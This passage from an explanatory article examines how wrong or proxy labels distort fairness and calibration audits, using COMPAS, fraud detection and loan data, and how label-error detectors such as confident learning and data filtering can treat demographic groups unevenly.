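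Wrong labels can also hide a gap. If the model really caught 70% of the defaulters in group A and 58% in group B, and the errors were in A's file instead, the measured rate would be 58% for both groups.

The formula assumes that, among people with the same group and true outcome, label errors are unrelated to the model's predictions. But a borrower who often pays a few days late may get a high risk score and also be more likely to be wrongly recorded as a defaulter. The measured true positive rate in B would be 77% if the model refused all 120 mislabelled repayers, and 54% if it approved them all. So even an auditor who knew the noise rate exactly could not work out the real gap without knowing more about whose labels were wrong.

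### How little it takes to overturn a conclusion about COMPAS

Sensitivity analysis deals with this problem by calculating the range of results that a given amount of error allows. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, by Riccardo Fogliato, Alexandra Chouldechova and Max G'Sell, applies it to ProPublica's table, where the label records an arrest rather than an offence. The positive class is again rearrest. The researchers call people who reoffended without being rearrested "hidden recidivists", and use α for their share of the whole group. The noise rate ρ₁ is instead their share of the group's reoffenders.

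To simplify, they assume that police never arrest an innocent person and that black defendants' labels are all correct, which means every hidden recidivist is white. They consider both assumptions implausible. The second is less drastic than it sounds, because α can also stand for how much more hidden reoffending there is among white defendants than among black defendants. But for robbery and assault, the arrest data described earlier suggest that police may miss a larger share of black offenders than of white offenders.

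ProPublica's uncorrected table gives rearrest rates of 51% for black and 39% for white defendants. In the paper's hypothetical scenario, both groups reoffended at the same rate, which requires an α of 12%, or about 294 of the 2,454 white defendants. The result depends on those 294 people's scores. Applying the paper's bounds to ProPublica's counts gives these figures.

| | White, as recorded | White, if all 294 had low scores | White, if all 294 had medium or high scores | White, if the 294 scored like those rearrested | Black, as recorded |
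|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 23% | 29% | 5% | 16% | 45% |
| False negative rate | 48% | 60% | 37% | 48% | 28% |
| Precision | 59% | 59% | 94% | 77% | 63% |

The disparities ProPublica reported remain in all of these cases. Black defendants who did not reoffend still have medium or high scores more often than white defendants who did not, and white reoffenders still have low scores more often than black reoffenders. The two gaps can't both shrink, because the gap in false positive rates shrinks only if fewer than 23% of the hidden recidivists had medium or high scores, while the gap in false negative rates shrinks only if more than 52% did. In this analysis, the gaps remain, and mostly grow, when black and white defendants reoffend at equal rates, which counts against the common reply to ProPublica that the gaps merely reflected different rates of reoffending.

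Northpointe's defence, that a medium or high score was about equally reliable for both races, is much more fragile. If the hidden recidivists scored like the white defendants whom police did rearrest, 77% of white defendants with a medium or high score would be reoffenders, compared with 63% of black defendants with such a score.

Defenders of COMPAS also relied on calibration, which here means that people with the same score are rearrested at the same rate whatever their race. A standard statistical test on ProPublica's table finds no significant difference between these rates. It would find one if just 20 white defendants had reoffended without being recorded as recidivists, provided all 20 had a score of 8, where the recorded rates already differ most. If no more than about a tenth of the reoffenders at any score could be missing from the records, it would take 30 such defendants.

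Twenty people out of 2,454 is very few, but the number comes from a search for the most damaging arrangement, and scores can fail a significance test without being badly wrong. A second test, based on regression, is less sensitive to wrong labels. It could fail at an α of 4% if the hidden recidivists had unfavourable scores, and at 7% it might fail whatever their scores were. By ProPublica's counts, 7% corresponds to police missing about 15% of the white defendants who reoffended.

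The researchers also built their own risk score from records of people sentenced in Pennsylvania. It appeared to overestimate the risk for white offenders. That apparent bias could disappear if 1,001 of the 31,607 white offenders had reoffended without being caught, which would be 6.9% of all the white offenders who reoffended. A court that adjusted the score to remove the bias would lower the predicted risk for white offenders, possibly only because police had caught fewer of those who reoffended.

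The ranges are wide because the researchers assume almost nothing about who the hidden recidivists are. COMPAS has a measured AUC of 0.69 among white defendants, but with an α of 12%, the true AUC could be anywhere from 0.51, barely better than guessing, to 0.84. In the paper's simulations, the hidden recidivists were spread across the scores, so the extremes are probably too pessimistic.

### Bounds for other datasets

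*The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) turned this kind of analysis into general software. The user specifies how the recorded outcome might differ from the real one and how many labels could be wrong, and a solver finds the largest and smallest values a fairness measure could take. The software reproduced the COMPAS bounds exactly. When the researchers added the assumption that errors depend only on race and the true outcome, the range for the false negative rate shrank to a single value, as the formula for one-way errors predicts. They warn that an unrealistic assumption can also narrow the range this much, and advise running the analysis with few assumptions first.

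In models trained on 14 datasets common in fairness research, demographic parity was the most robust measure and predictive parity the most fragile. For a model trained to satisfy equalized odds on Adult, the worst-case gap reached its maximum when up to 5% of the labels could be wrong and up to 5% of the population could be missing from the data. One reason may be that women with incomes above $50,000 make up less than 4% of the table, so the wrong labels could include all of them. Real errors are unlikely to be so concentrated, but an auditor who wants to rule this out needs evidence about where the errors are.

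### Calibration in small groups

An audit of calibration can also pass a model that it should fail. Suppose that among borrowers with a certain score, the file lists 52% of each group as defaulters. If A's labels are correct but the file wrongly lists 20% of B's repayers as defaulters, the true default rate at that score is 52% in A and 40% in B. Zhang, Salaudeen and Ghassemi prove in *On Group Sufficiency Under Label Bias* that when noise rates differ between groups, equal calibration on the recorded labels generally means unequal calibration on the true ones. If the noise rates are the same in every group, a model that is equally calibrated on the recorded labels is also equally calibrated on the true ones.

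They propose a training method that corrects for the difference. On the Adult dataset, with artificial label errors added for one sex, it cut the average calibration gap from 2.9 points to 1.6, close to the 1.3 points of a model trained on clean labels. But in that test the method used the exact noise rates, which nobody can estimate from the data without further assumptions.

In *Quantifying and Mitigating the Impact of Label Errors on Model Disparity Metrics*, Adebayo, Hall and colleagues (2023) measured the effects of label errors in test data and in training data separately. They used a bank's credit data, online comments that people had rated for toxicity, and Californian census data on income, employment and public health insurance. Their main measure was expected calibration error. To compute it, they sorted predictions into ten bins by confidence, compared the average confidence in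 each bin with the share of predictions that were correct, and averaged the differences.

One experiment kept each model fixed and flipped up to 30% of the test labels at random. On the income task, flipping 10% changed the calibration error by at least 20%. Another experiment flipped labels in the training data before training and scored every model on the same unaltered test set. Flipping even 5% noticeably changed the results for the smallest group. Overall, the smallest group's calibration error changed 1.5 times as much, in percentage terms, as the largest group's.

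Adebayo and colleagues suggest that label errors leave a model with too few correct examples to learn from in a small group. This makes sense for errors in the training data, but not in the test data, because test errors don't change the model and the flips affect about the same share of each group. The model's confidence may matter more. If a model is 95% confident and right 95% of the time, flipping 10% of the test labels makes it appear right only 86% of the time. If it is 50% confident and right half the time, the flips don't change its apparent accuracy on average. A group with more confident predictions will therefore show a larger shift. Random variation is also greater in a small group.

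The percentages can also make small changes look large. A rise in calibration error from 1 point to 1.2 is a 20% change but hardly matters to a borrower. All the errors were artificial, and the label in the credit data came from the bank's own estimate of the chance of default. Still, methods designed for noisy labels did not remove the difference between groups. In a test on altered photographs, they kept calibration steady for the larger group until about 25% of the training labels were wrong, but calibration for the smaller group worsened at much lower error rates.

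### When noise makes a model look fair

Vargas and Delgadillo (2026), in *Analysis of Performance and Fairness of Classification Algorithms*, found a seemingly more comforting result: as label noise increased, accuracy generally fell, but measured unfairness stayed level or declined. They flipped up to 40% of the labels in Adult, COMPAS, German Credit and a dataset of online students, choosing records at random regardless of group. They then trained three common kinds of model, repeating each test ten times. They measured unfairness as the average of the gaps in true positive rates and false positive rates between groups.

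The noise was added before each table was split into training and test sets, so labels in the test data were flipped too. ProPublica's counts for the COMPAS scores show how misleading this can be when a medium or high score is treated as a positive prediction and 40% of the labels in both groups are flipped.

| | Original labels | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate, black and white defendants | 72%, 52% | 62%, 38% |
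| False positive rate, black and white defendants | 45%, 23% | 56%, 32% |
| Average of the two gaps | 21 points | 24 points |
| Accuracy | 65% | 53% |

The average gap hardly changes, although the labels now carry very little information about who was rearrested. If half the labels were flipped, they would carry none, and each group's true and false positive rates would both equal the share of the group with a medium or high score, which is 59% for black and 35% for white defendants. The average gap would then equal the demographic parity gap and would no longer reveal anything about errors.

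A falling gap is no more reassuring, because training on noisy labels can produce a model that gives nearly everyone the same prediction, which leaves almost no gap in either rate. Vargas and Delgadillo warn that noise may "artificially inflate fairness scores". Scoring the same models on the original test labels would have shown how much of the change came from the models and how much from the altered test labels.

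The COMPAS results are also puzzling because accuracy did not fall consistently, even though a perfect model can match only about 60% of the test labels when 40% of them are flipped at random.

### Counting false alarms in fraud detection

Companies that screen for fraud often limit the false positive rate, for example to 1% of honest customers. They choose the cut-off by testing the model on labelled data. Undetected fraud is labelled as honest in this data, so each time the model catches one of these cases, the test counts a false positive and makes the model look worse than it is.

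Suppose 10,000 accounts include 1,000 frauds, 200 of which the company has recorded as honest. The model flags 1% of the 9,000 honest accounts, or 90, and 70% of the frauds, including 140 of the 200 recorded as honest. The measured false positive rate is (90 + 140)/9,200, or 2.5%. A company that limits this rate to 1% would raise its cut-off and let more fraud through.

Tittelfitz proposes correcting the test labels first. The method assumes that fraud may be mislabeled as honest but never the reverse, and that the company knows the true fraud rate from past experience or expert checks. The company can then relabel suspicious accounts as fraud until the share of accounts labeled fraud matches that rate.

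The obvious way to choose which accounts to relabel as fraud is to take those with the highest scores from the model under test, but this hides the model's false alarms, because the honest accounts it scores highest are relabelled first. In the example, the company would relabel the top 200 of the 230 flagged accounts that it had recorded as honest. Only 30 false alarms would remain among 9,000 accounts, a measured rate of 0.3% when the real one is 1%. Tittelfitz proves that this method never overestimates the false positive rate, and that no other method with the same fraud rate and number of relabelling mistakes gives a lower estimate.

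The alternative is to use other models to select which accounts to relabel. Tittelfitz divides the training data into separate slices, trains a small "micro-model" on each, and relabels the accounts that get the most votes from these models. The micro-models also make mistakes, but not always about the same customers as the model under test.

The main experiment used Amazon account registrations. Accounts that Amazon identified as fraudulent only after a cut-off date stayed labelled as legitimate, so the label errors came from real delays in detecting fraud. Each row shows what Amazon would measure at a given true rate.

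| Real false positive rate | No cleaning | Cleanlab | Micro-models | Model under test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.9% | 2.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| 2% | 4.5% | 3.9% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| 4% | 7.1% | 6.6% | 2.8% | 1.0% |
| 8% | 11.7% | 11.2% | 7.4% | 5.9% |

Micro-models came closest in every row, but their estimates were still too low. A company that used them to try to flag 1% of honest customers would flag between 2% and 4%. If it relied on the model under test, it would flag 4%. Without cleaning, it would flag under 1%, which is better for customers but lets more fraud through. On a public dataset of card payments, where Tittelfitz artificially hid 30% of the frauds, micro-models measured the 1% rate almost exactly, so artificial errors may make the method look better than it is.

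The problem is also smaller where fraud is rare. Between 5% and 25% of the Amazon registrations were fraudulent, compared with 0.18% of the payments in a table of European card payments. Hiding 30% of the frauds in that table barely changed the measured false positive rate, because the hidden frauds were such a small share of the payments labelled honest.

Both the fraud labels and the assumed fraud rate can be wrong. When a cardholder disputes a purchase she made herself, an honest payment gets a fraud label, and the method never changes a fraud label back. The fraud rate may be wrong because experts can miss a fraud that leaves no trace, and past rates are a poor guide when fraudsters change their methods. If the company sets the rate too high, it will relabel honest customers as frauds and underestimate its false alarms. To compare older and younger customers, it would need a separate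 fraud rate for each group. With only an overall rate, it could relabel too many people in one group and too few in the other, creating a false gap between them.

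## How software decides that a label is probably wrong

A bank can rarely check every label against its original files, so it may use software to list suspect labels. The software works only from the table, so it can't check what really happened to any borrower. It looks for records whose labels don't fit the pattern formed by the others. The best-known method is confident learning, which the program Cleanlab uses.

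### Confident learning, step by step

*Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) describes a procedure that needs only the recorded labels and a model's predicted probabilities, so it works with almost any kind of model.

1. Predict each record's outcome with a model that hasn't seen that record. The software splits the table into, for example, four parts, trains a model on three of them and predicts the fourth, then repeats this until it has predictions for every part. A model that had trained on a record might have memorised its label, including a wrong one.
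2. Set a threshold for each class. The threshold for "defaulted" is the average probability of default among the records labelled "defaulted". The threshold for "repaid" is the average probability of repayment among the records labelled "repaid".
3. Give each record a probable label. This is the class whose threshold the record's probability reaches. If it reaches both thresholds, the class with the higher probability wins. If it reaches neither, the record stays out of the count.
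4. Count the records by recorded label and probable label. Those with two different labels are the suspects. Scaling the counts up to include the records left out gives an estimate of the noise rates.
5. Rank the suspects, starting with those whose recorded label has the lowest predicted probability.

A simpler method would flag every label that differs from the model's best guess, which for two classes means a cut-off of 50%. This works badly when one class is rare. Suppose a fraud model gives recorded frauds an average fraud probability of 20%, and applications recorded as honest an average honest probability of 99%. A 50% cut-off would not flag an application labelled honest with a 30% probability of fraud. Confident learning would, because the fraud probability is above the average for recorded frauds and the honest probability, 70%, is below the average for applications recorded as honest.

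### Ten invented loans

In this example, one in five borrowers in group A defaulted, compared with three in five in group B. The bank recorded two of the ten outcomes wrongly, both in group B.

| Loan | Group | What happened | Recorded label | Predicted probability of default | Probable label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Repaid | Repaid | 5% | Repaid |
| 2 | A | Repaid | Repaid | 10% | Repaid |
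| 3 | A | Repaid | Repaid | 10% | Repaid |
| 4 | A | Repaid | Repaid | 15% | Repaid |
| 5 | A | Defaulted | Defaulted | 10% | **Repaid** |
| 6 | B | Defaulted | Defaulted | 80% | Defaulted |
| 7 | B | Defaulted | Defaulted | 70% | Defaulted |
| 8 | B | Defaulted | Repaid | 70% | **Defaulted** |
| 9 | B | Repaid | Repaid | 40% | None |
| 10 | B | Repaid | Defaulted | 60% | Defaulted |

The recorded defaulters are loans 5, 6, 7 and 10. Their default probabilities are 10%, 80%, 70% and 60%, so the threshold for "defaulted" is the average, 55%. The six loans recorded as repaid have repayment probabilities of 95%, 90%, 90%, 85%, 30% and 60%, so the threshold for "repaid" is their average, 75%. Loan 9 reaches neither threshold.

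| | Probably defaulted | Probably repaid | No probable label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded as defaulted | 3 | 1 (loan 5) | 0 |
| Recorded as repaid | 1 (loan 8) | 4 | 1 (loan 9) |

The software flags loans 5 and 8. Loan 8 is mislabeled, because a clerk recorded a default as a repayment. But the label of loan 5 is correct. The borrower had a steady job and a good credit history, then lost the job and stopped paying. Loan 5 is at the top of the list because the model gives its recorded label a probability of only 10%, compared with 30% for loan 8. The software misses loan 10, a repaid loan recorded as a default, because the model also predicted a default.

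The model's prediction for loan 5 wasn't wrong either. If 100 borrowers have a true risk of 10%, about 10 of them will default, and the software will flag all 10 even if every label in the table is correct. A borrower in group B who lost a job in the same way might have had a predicted risk of 60%, and the software would have accepted the label. The software is therefore more likely to flag correctly recorded defaults in the group with fewer defaults, and correctly recorded repayments in the group with more. If the bank changed both flagged labels, the recorded default rates, which were correct, would rise from 60% to 80% in group B and fall from 20% to 0% in the other group.

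The estimated noise rates look much more accurate than the list of flagged loans. To include loan 9, the software scales the second row of counts from five loans to six, making it 1.2 and 4.8. It then estimates that the bank recorded 1.2 of 4.2 defaulters as repaid, or 29%, and 1 of 5.8 repayers as defaulted, or 17%. The true rates are 25% and 17%. The estimates are close only because the false alarm on loan 5 offsets the missed error on loan 10. They also don't show how the error rate differs between groups. The software flags one loan in five in each group, but the true error rate is zero in A and 40% in B.

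### When the method is guaranteed to work

Northcutt and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, confident learning finds all the wrong labels and no others. One condition is that the chance of an error depends only on the true class, which rules out group-dependent noise. Another is that the model's predictions are good enough to put every record on the correct side of the thresholds. A good model can meet this second condition for photographs, such as their example of a dog labelled "fox", because the dog is visible. The condition is harder to meet for loan applications, which don't show whether the applicant will lose a job next year.

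George, Nodet and colleagues (2024) discuss this difficulty in *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models*. If 99% of cases with certain features belong to one class and 1% to another, it isn't obvious whether a label from the 1% is a mistake. By convention, they count a label as wrong if its true probability, given the features, is below a chosen level. They acknowledge that this convention may not suit work on fairness, where unusual cases may matter most. With a level of 15%, loan 5 would count as mislabelled although the bank's record is true.

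The share of flags that are correct varies widely, even for data that people can check by eye. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets*, human reviewers checked labels that confident learning had flagged in several well-known datasets and found that, on average, 51% were wrong. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) reports that 92% to 97% of flags were correct in one set of small images, but only 46% to 80% in photographs of food. No such figures exist for the credit tables, which have no verified labels.

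### Other ways to find suspects

Other detectors also look for labels that fit badly with the rest of the table, but they measure the misfit differently.

Some programs use voting. They train several models, either of different kinds or on different samples of the table, and flag a record if most of the models predict a label other than the recorded one. A stricter version flags a record only if none of the models predicts the recorded label, which produces fewer false alarms but misses more errors. Other programs compare a record with its neighbours, such as the 15 borrowers with the most similar features, and flag it if most of them have the other label.

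A third approach uses the training loss, which measures how badly the model predicts a label. A common version is the negative logarithm of the label's predicted probability, which is 2.3 for loan 5 and 0.05 for loan 1. Models tend to learn common patterns early in training and exceptions later, so some detectors track each record's margin throughout training. The margin is the probability of the recorded label minus that of the most likely alternative. A label is suspicious if its margin stays low or negative for most of training.

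Influence functions estimate how a model's error on one record would change if another record counted slightly more in training, without retraining the model. Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026), in *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions*, tested them on images of handwritten 4s and 9s after relabelling 20% of the 9s as 4s. They looked for training images that increased the model's error on test images it had misclassified. With one cut-off, this method flagged almost 90% of the changed labels and only 0.4% of the others. A bank would find this harder because it would need test labels it could trust, and defaulters are much harder to tell from repayers than 4s are from 9s.

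All these detectors would probably flag the label on loan 5. Most similar borrowers repaid, so the label would differ from most of its neighbours' labels and from the voting models' predictions, and its training loss would be high.

### How well detectors work on tables

George and colleagues compared ten detection methods on 19 datasets, nine of tables and ten of text. Each dataset had correct labels and a second set produced by crude rules, such as one that labels any film review containing the word "pleasant" as positive. The rules mislabeled between 3% and 50% of the records, depending on the dataset. The researchers trained about 3 million models in all.

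On most datasets, correcting the labels of the 10% of records that the detectors ranked most suspicious improved the final model more than correcting a random 10%. But no detector was clearly the best, and results on random errors didn't predict results on the errors that the rules produced. This is a problem because researchers often test label-cleaning methods only on random errors.

Deciding how many records to distrust was also hard. The usual approach is to try several cut-offs and keep the one that works best on a separate validation set. When that set contained the same kind of errors as the training data, the cut-off that scored best usually flagged no records. A bank would need verified labels to choose a good cut-off, and George and colleagues point out that it might do better to train on those labels directly.

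Detectors worked better on datasets where the underlying model made good predictions, which is a bad sign for German Credit. Cleanlab's tutorial flags 173 of the table's 1,000 loans, but its model was right about only 73.6% of the loans set aside for testing. Calling every loan in the table good would be right 70% of the time. A model that is 73.6% accurate would disagree with about 264 of the 1,000 labels even if all of them were correct. Most of the 173 flagged loans could therefore be ones whose outcomes were hard to predict. The five loans that the tutorial shows as most suspicious are all labeled "bad", which fits the pattern of loan 5.

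### Rare outcomes and calibration

George and colleagues found that detectors were usually more likely to flag labels in the rarer class as wrong. They suggest that wrong labels are harder to tell from correct ones when a class has few examples to learn from. In fraud data, fraud is the rarer class, so a detector could fill its list of suspected errors with correctly recorded frauds.

Poor calibration is partly why correct labels in a rare class can look suspicious, according to *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (Chibane, George and colleagues, 2025). A model is calibrated if, for instance, 20% of the records to which it gives a 20% probability of fraud really are fraudulent. Models trained on unbalanced data are often too confident about the common class and not confident enough about the rare one. In a small artificial example, the researchers put 10% of the records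 in the rare class and flipped five labels in each class. Without calibration, the ten most suspicious records all came from the rare class.

Their solution is to calibrate the model's probabilities, adjusting them with a separate set of labelled records, before looking for suspect labels. They tested this on the same 19 datasets. Without calibration, the detectors removed records from the rarer classes disproportionately fast, but with it they removed records from rare and common classes at about the same rate. Calibration started to help with a few dozen records, and the benefit levelled off in the hundreds. Calibrating on records with wrong labels helped less, but didn't make the results significantly worse than no calibration.

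One of their examples, which resembles fraud detection, uses a set of text messages, about 10% of which were spam. Without calibration, the five most suspicious labels were all "spam", and three of those labels were correct. With calibration, the list included two spam messages that the rules had wrongly labelled as legitimate. Errors of this kind are more serious for a company that wants to catch fraud.

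Calibration would not help the borrower with loan 5, however, because her predicted risk of 10% was already right for people like her, and she was among the 10% who defaulted. The experiments also measured balance between outcomes, not between groups of people. A detector could flag defaults and repayments equally often overall while flagging mostly defaults in one group and mostly repayments in the other.

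### Choosing a detector for each table

More recent comparisons also find that no method is best everywhere. Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025), in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, tested detectors on images and tables. They had each detector flag as many records as there were errors, then measured the share of errors it missed. The most reliable detector averaged the model's probability for each label over the whole of training, then compared the recorded label's average with the highest average among the other labels. Most methods other than confident learning worked better with predictions from a model that had trained on the record being checked than from one that had not.

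The result on Pickler and colleagues' credit fraud table is a poor guide to how a detector would perform at a bank. They cut the table from about 285,000 rows to 1,476, with one fraud for every two honest cases. Frauds are far rarer in the full table, so false alarms could easily outnumber real errors. A bank also wouldn't know how many labels were wrong, so it wouldn't know how many records to flag.

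If the best detector depends on the table, software might be able to choose a detector based on the table's characteristics. *Adaptive Ensemble Selection for Noisy Labels on Tabular Data* (Ali, Kang and Seneviratne, 2026) describes such a system. The system computes 19 numbers from a table, such as the balance between its classes and the correlations between its columns, and uses them to set how much weight to give each of eight detectors, including confident learning.

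Across eight datasets, the combination did about as well as confident learning alone. It did better on some, including a table of genetic variants, and worse on others, including a table of chess positions. On Adult, which method did better depended on the amount of noise. Detectors that look for unusual features and ignore the label were of little use, which makes sense because a borrower with a wrong label can have ordinary features.

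The way Ali and colleagues added errors makes these results hard to apply to loans. They trained a model on the original labels, found the records whose labels had the lowest probability under the model, and changed those labels. In a table with two outcomes, this replaces an unlikely label with a likely one. A correctly recorded default like loan 5 would become a false repayment that looks entirely normal. At low error rates, most of the errors in the test are therefore ones that any detector that looks for unlikely labels should miss. Real banks may make some errors like this, but a clerk who hits the wrong key would usually replace a likely label with an unlikely one.

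### Which groups the software flags

When Guha and colleagues ran Cleanlab on their five datasets, it flagged a larger share of the privileged group in most cases. They used a simple linear model and reported only statistically significant differences between groups. The pattern was similar when they combined two characteristics, for example by comparing white men with black women.

Guha and colleagues offer two possible explanations for their results on label errors, missing values and extreme values. One is that errors really are spread evenly across groups defined by race, sex or age. The other, which they suspect is true of label errors, is that some groups have more errors but the software is worse at finding them in those groups.

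Their results on missing values give some support to the second reading. Missing values are the only errors that software can always find, because the cell is empty. In four of six comparisons, they were more common in the disadvantaged group. But this is indirect evidence about labels, since an applicant may leave a question blank for reasons unrelated to how the bank records a default.

A simple identity shows why flags alone can't settle the matter:

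share flagged = true error rate × share of errors found ÷ share of flags that are right.

Suppose 5% of the labels are wrong in each of two groups, and the software finds half of the errors in both. If half of its flags are right in the first group, it flags 5% of that group. If only a quarter are right in the second group, because outcomes there are harder to predict, it flags 10%. The second group then appears to have twice the error rate. This could explain some of the extra flags for men in the Adult dataset, since more men than women have incomes near the $50,000 threshold.

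Guha and colleagues also compared the direction of the suspected errors, meaning whether a label was wrongly positive or wrongly negative. In most cases, they found no significant difference between groups. The exception was the heart data, where a positive label means priority for care. In the privileged group, 57.7% of the flagged labels were positive, compared with 52.2% in the disadvantaged group. If the software is right, errors in the privileged group's labels more often gave undeserved priority, while errors in the disadvantaged group's labels more often wrongly denied it. But these are predicted errors, and nobody could check them against the patients' files.

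### Errors that look like the rule

Errors that follow a pattern are the hardest to detect, because the model learns the pattern. Suppose 100 borrowers have the same features and all of them repaid. If a clerk accidentally records 10 of them as defaulters, a model will learn a default risk of about 10% for such borrowers, and the 10 wrong labels will stand out. Now suppose instead that the bank's system misreads payments from one branch and records 90 of the 100 as defaulters. The model will learn a risk of about 90%, so the 90 wrong labels will look normal and the software will treat the 10 correct ones as probable errors.

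The problem can arise even when far fewer than half of the labels are wrong. Suppose the bank records 5% of the repayers in group A as defaulters, and 30% of those in group B. For borrowers who are certain to repay, a model that can tell the groups apart will learn a default risk of 5% in A and 30% in B. These are also the probabilities it gives to the false default labels. The software ranks the least probable labels as the most suspect, so the errors in A come first. A bank with time to check only the top of the list would mostly correct the labels of the group that had fewer errors. This is one way Guha and colleagues' second reading could be true.

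Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, found that about 10.5% of the labels in a collection of 400,000 scanned documents were wrong. Yet the best model's predictions matched 98.8% of the recorded labels in the test set, so the model had presumably learned to reproduce most of the errors.

Errors in proxy labels can be even harder to detect. If police rarely make arrests for a certain offence in one district, nearly everyone there who commits it will have the label "not rearrested". The model will learn to predict no arrest, which matches the labels, so a detector can't find these errors by comparing the records with each other. Someone has to use evidence from outside the dataset, for example by investigating a random sample of cases in each group, including cases the software didn't flag.

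## What happens when suspected records are removed

The simplest response to a list of suspect labels is to filter the data by deleting those rows, then retrain the model. This removes any errors in the deleted records, along with any useful information they contain. Each deletion also changes the base rate of the person's group, because it removes one outcome from the count. In the loan examples that follow, default is the positive class.

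### Deleting correct labels

Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 past borrowers, 200 in each group defaulted, and every label is correct. The software still flags some of the defaults because its model gave them a low probability. It flags 5% of the defaults in A and 30% of those in B, and the bank deletes all the flagged defaults.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defaults before filtering | 200 of 1,000 (20%) | 200 of 1,000 (20%) |
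| Defaults deleted | 10 | 60 |
| Defaults after filtering | 190 of 990 (19.2%) | 140 of 940 (14.9%) |

A model trained on the filtered table will predict a lower default risk for B, although both groups default equally often. Applicants in B gain from this, because the bank will approve more of them or charge them less. But the bank loses money on defaults it didn't expect, and some people in B get loans they can't repay. If the bank has a fixed sum to lend, some applicants in A also lose loans to riskier applicants in B.

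The effect on decisions depends on which defaults the bank deletes. If the deletions were random among defaulters, a bank that refuses everyone with a learned risk above 50% would begin refusing at a true risk of 51.3% in A and 58.8% in B. But the software flags defaults by the borrowers with the lowest predicted risk. After filtering, a borrower with a true risk of 10% may have a predicted risk near zero. That wouldn't change a decision at a 50% cut-off, but it would affect the interest rate at a bank that sets rates by predicted risk. The error could also grow, because a model trained on the filtered table will give next year's defaults in B even lower probabilities.

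### Deleting only the errors

Even a filter that makes no mistakes can leave a group with the wrong base rate. Suppose that 400 of the 1,000 borrowers in group B defaulted, and that the bank wrongly recorded 120 of the 600 repayers (20%) as defaulters. The software finds exactly those 120 records.

| | Recorded defaults in B | Default rate |
|---|---|---|
| Errors left in | 520 of 1,000 | 52% |
| Errors deleted | 400 of 880 | 45.5% |
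| Errors corrected | 400 of 1,000 | 40% |

Deleting the 120 false defaults removes people who had repaid and should have been counted as repayers. The table then has 480 repayers instead of 600, so B still looks riskier than it is. To reach a 40% default rate by deletion alone, the bank would have to delete 200 of the 520 recorded defaults, at least 80 of them correct. The bank therefore can't judge a filter only by whether the resulting base rate looks right.

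In general, a perfect filter multiplies a group's odds of default by (1 − ρ₁)/(1 − ρ₀), where ρ₁ is the share of defaulters recorded as repayers and ρ₀ the share of repayers recorded as defaulters. The same is true of borrowers with any given features, so the formula also gives the true risk at which a bank with a 50% cut-off begins to refuse people:

(1 − ρ₀) / (2 − ρ₀ − ρ₁).

| Errors in the file | Left in | Deleted | Corrected |
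|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of repayers only | 37.5% | 44.4% | 50% |
| 20% of defaulters only | 62.5% | 55.6% | 50% |
| 20% of both | 50% | 50% | 50% |

With errors in one direction, perfect deletion moves the cut-off a little more than halfway back to where it should be. This helps the repayers in B whom the bank would otherwise refuse, though they still face a stricter standard than people in a group with correct labels. When the two noise rates are equal, deletion restores the true base rate exactly.

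Confident learning has an optional step that can repair the rest of the damage. *Mitigating Label Bias in Machine Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes how the software can give the remaining records of each class a new weight before retraining. If each of the 480 repayers left in B counted as 1.25 people, the default rate would return to 40%. But the usual weights apply to a class across the whole table. Suppose group A also has 1,000 borrowers and 400 defaults, all correctly recorded. The two groups together have 1,080 of their 1,200 repayers left, so each remaining repayer gets a weight of about 1.11. The default rate becomes 42.9% in B and 37.5% in A, although A's rate was correct at 40% before the weighting. Separate weights for each group would solve this, but they require an estimate of each group's noise rates.

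### High-income defaults at LendingClub

Boddupalli (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Calibration*, measured how unevenly a filter could affect real borrowers. The data cover 1,344,936 loans that LendingClub, an American online lender, made between 2007 and 2018. About 20% of the loans ended in default, which here means that the lender charged them off, and borrowers repaid the rest in full.

Boddupalli trained a model on the loan amount, the interest rate, and the borrower's income and debt-to-income ratio. The model predicted each loan's risk of default without having trained on that loan. The filter treated a default as label noise if the loan's predicted risk was below 15%.

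| Annual income | Defaults | Treated as noise | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over $100,000 | 44,069 | 1,057 | 2.40% |
| $50,000 to $100,000 | 135,197 | 1,345 | 0.99% |
| Under $50,000 | 89,293 | 339 | 0.38% |

The filter was about six times as likely to discard a high earner's default as a low earner's. Nothing suggests that these labels were wrong, since some high earners do default.

If LendingClub had trained a new model on the filtered data, high-income applicants would probably have benefited, because the data would have contained fewer of their defaults. Low-income applicants would have looked slightly riskier by comparison. The people who lent the money would have paid for any extra defaults.

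The benefit would have been small, though. The filter discarded only about 1% of all defaults. If two groups both defaulted at 20% and lost 2.40% and 0.38% of their defaults, their recorded rates would be 19.6% and 19.9%. Cramér's V, which measures association from 0 to 1, was 0.067 between income and being discarded, and ranged from about 0.03 to 0.07 across the thresholds Boddupalli tried. The study didn't retrain a model on the filtered data, so the effect on applicants is an inference.

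The 15% threshold is also stricter than it sounds. To make up for the small number of defaults, Boddupalli gave each default about four times the weight of a repaid loan in training, which raises the predicted risks. If the four-feature model was trained this way, a prediction of 15% corresponds to a real risk of about 4%. Applying the same threshold to unweighted predictions would discard many more defaults, which could widen or narrow the gap between income groups.

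A fuller model with 11 features helps explain the pattern. It correctly predicted 73% of low-income defaults but only 56% of high-income ones. Removing income from the features cut this gap from about 17 percentage points to 7.5, and also removing the interest rate cut it to 3.6. High-income defaulters had lower interest rates (median 14.5%) than low-income defaulters (median 15.3%), so a model trained on the rate learns the lender's earlier opinion of who was safe. A filter based on such a model will tend to discard the defaults that proved this opinion wrong, which are some of the most useful records the lender has.

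### Rare cases

Filters can also fail for people who resemble few others in the table. In *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise*, Liu (2021) studied this problem for methods that keep every record and adjust the training for label errors. One such method, loss correction, uses known noise rates to work back from the recorded labels to the true ones.

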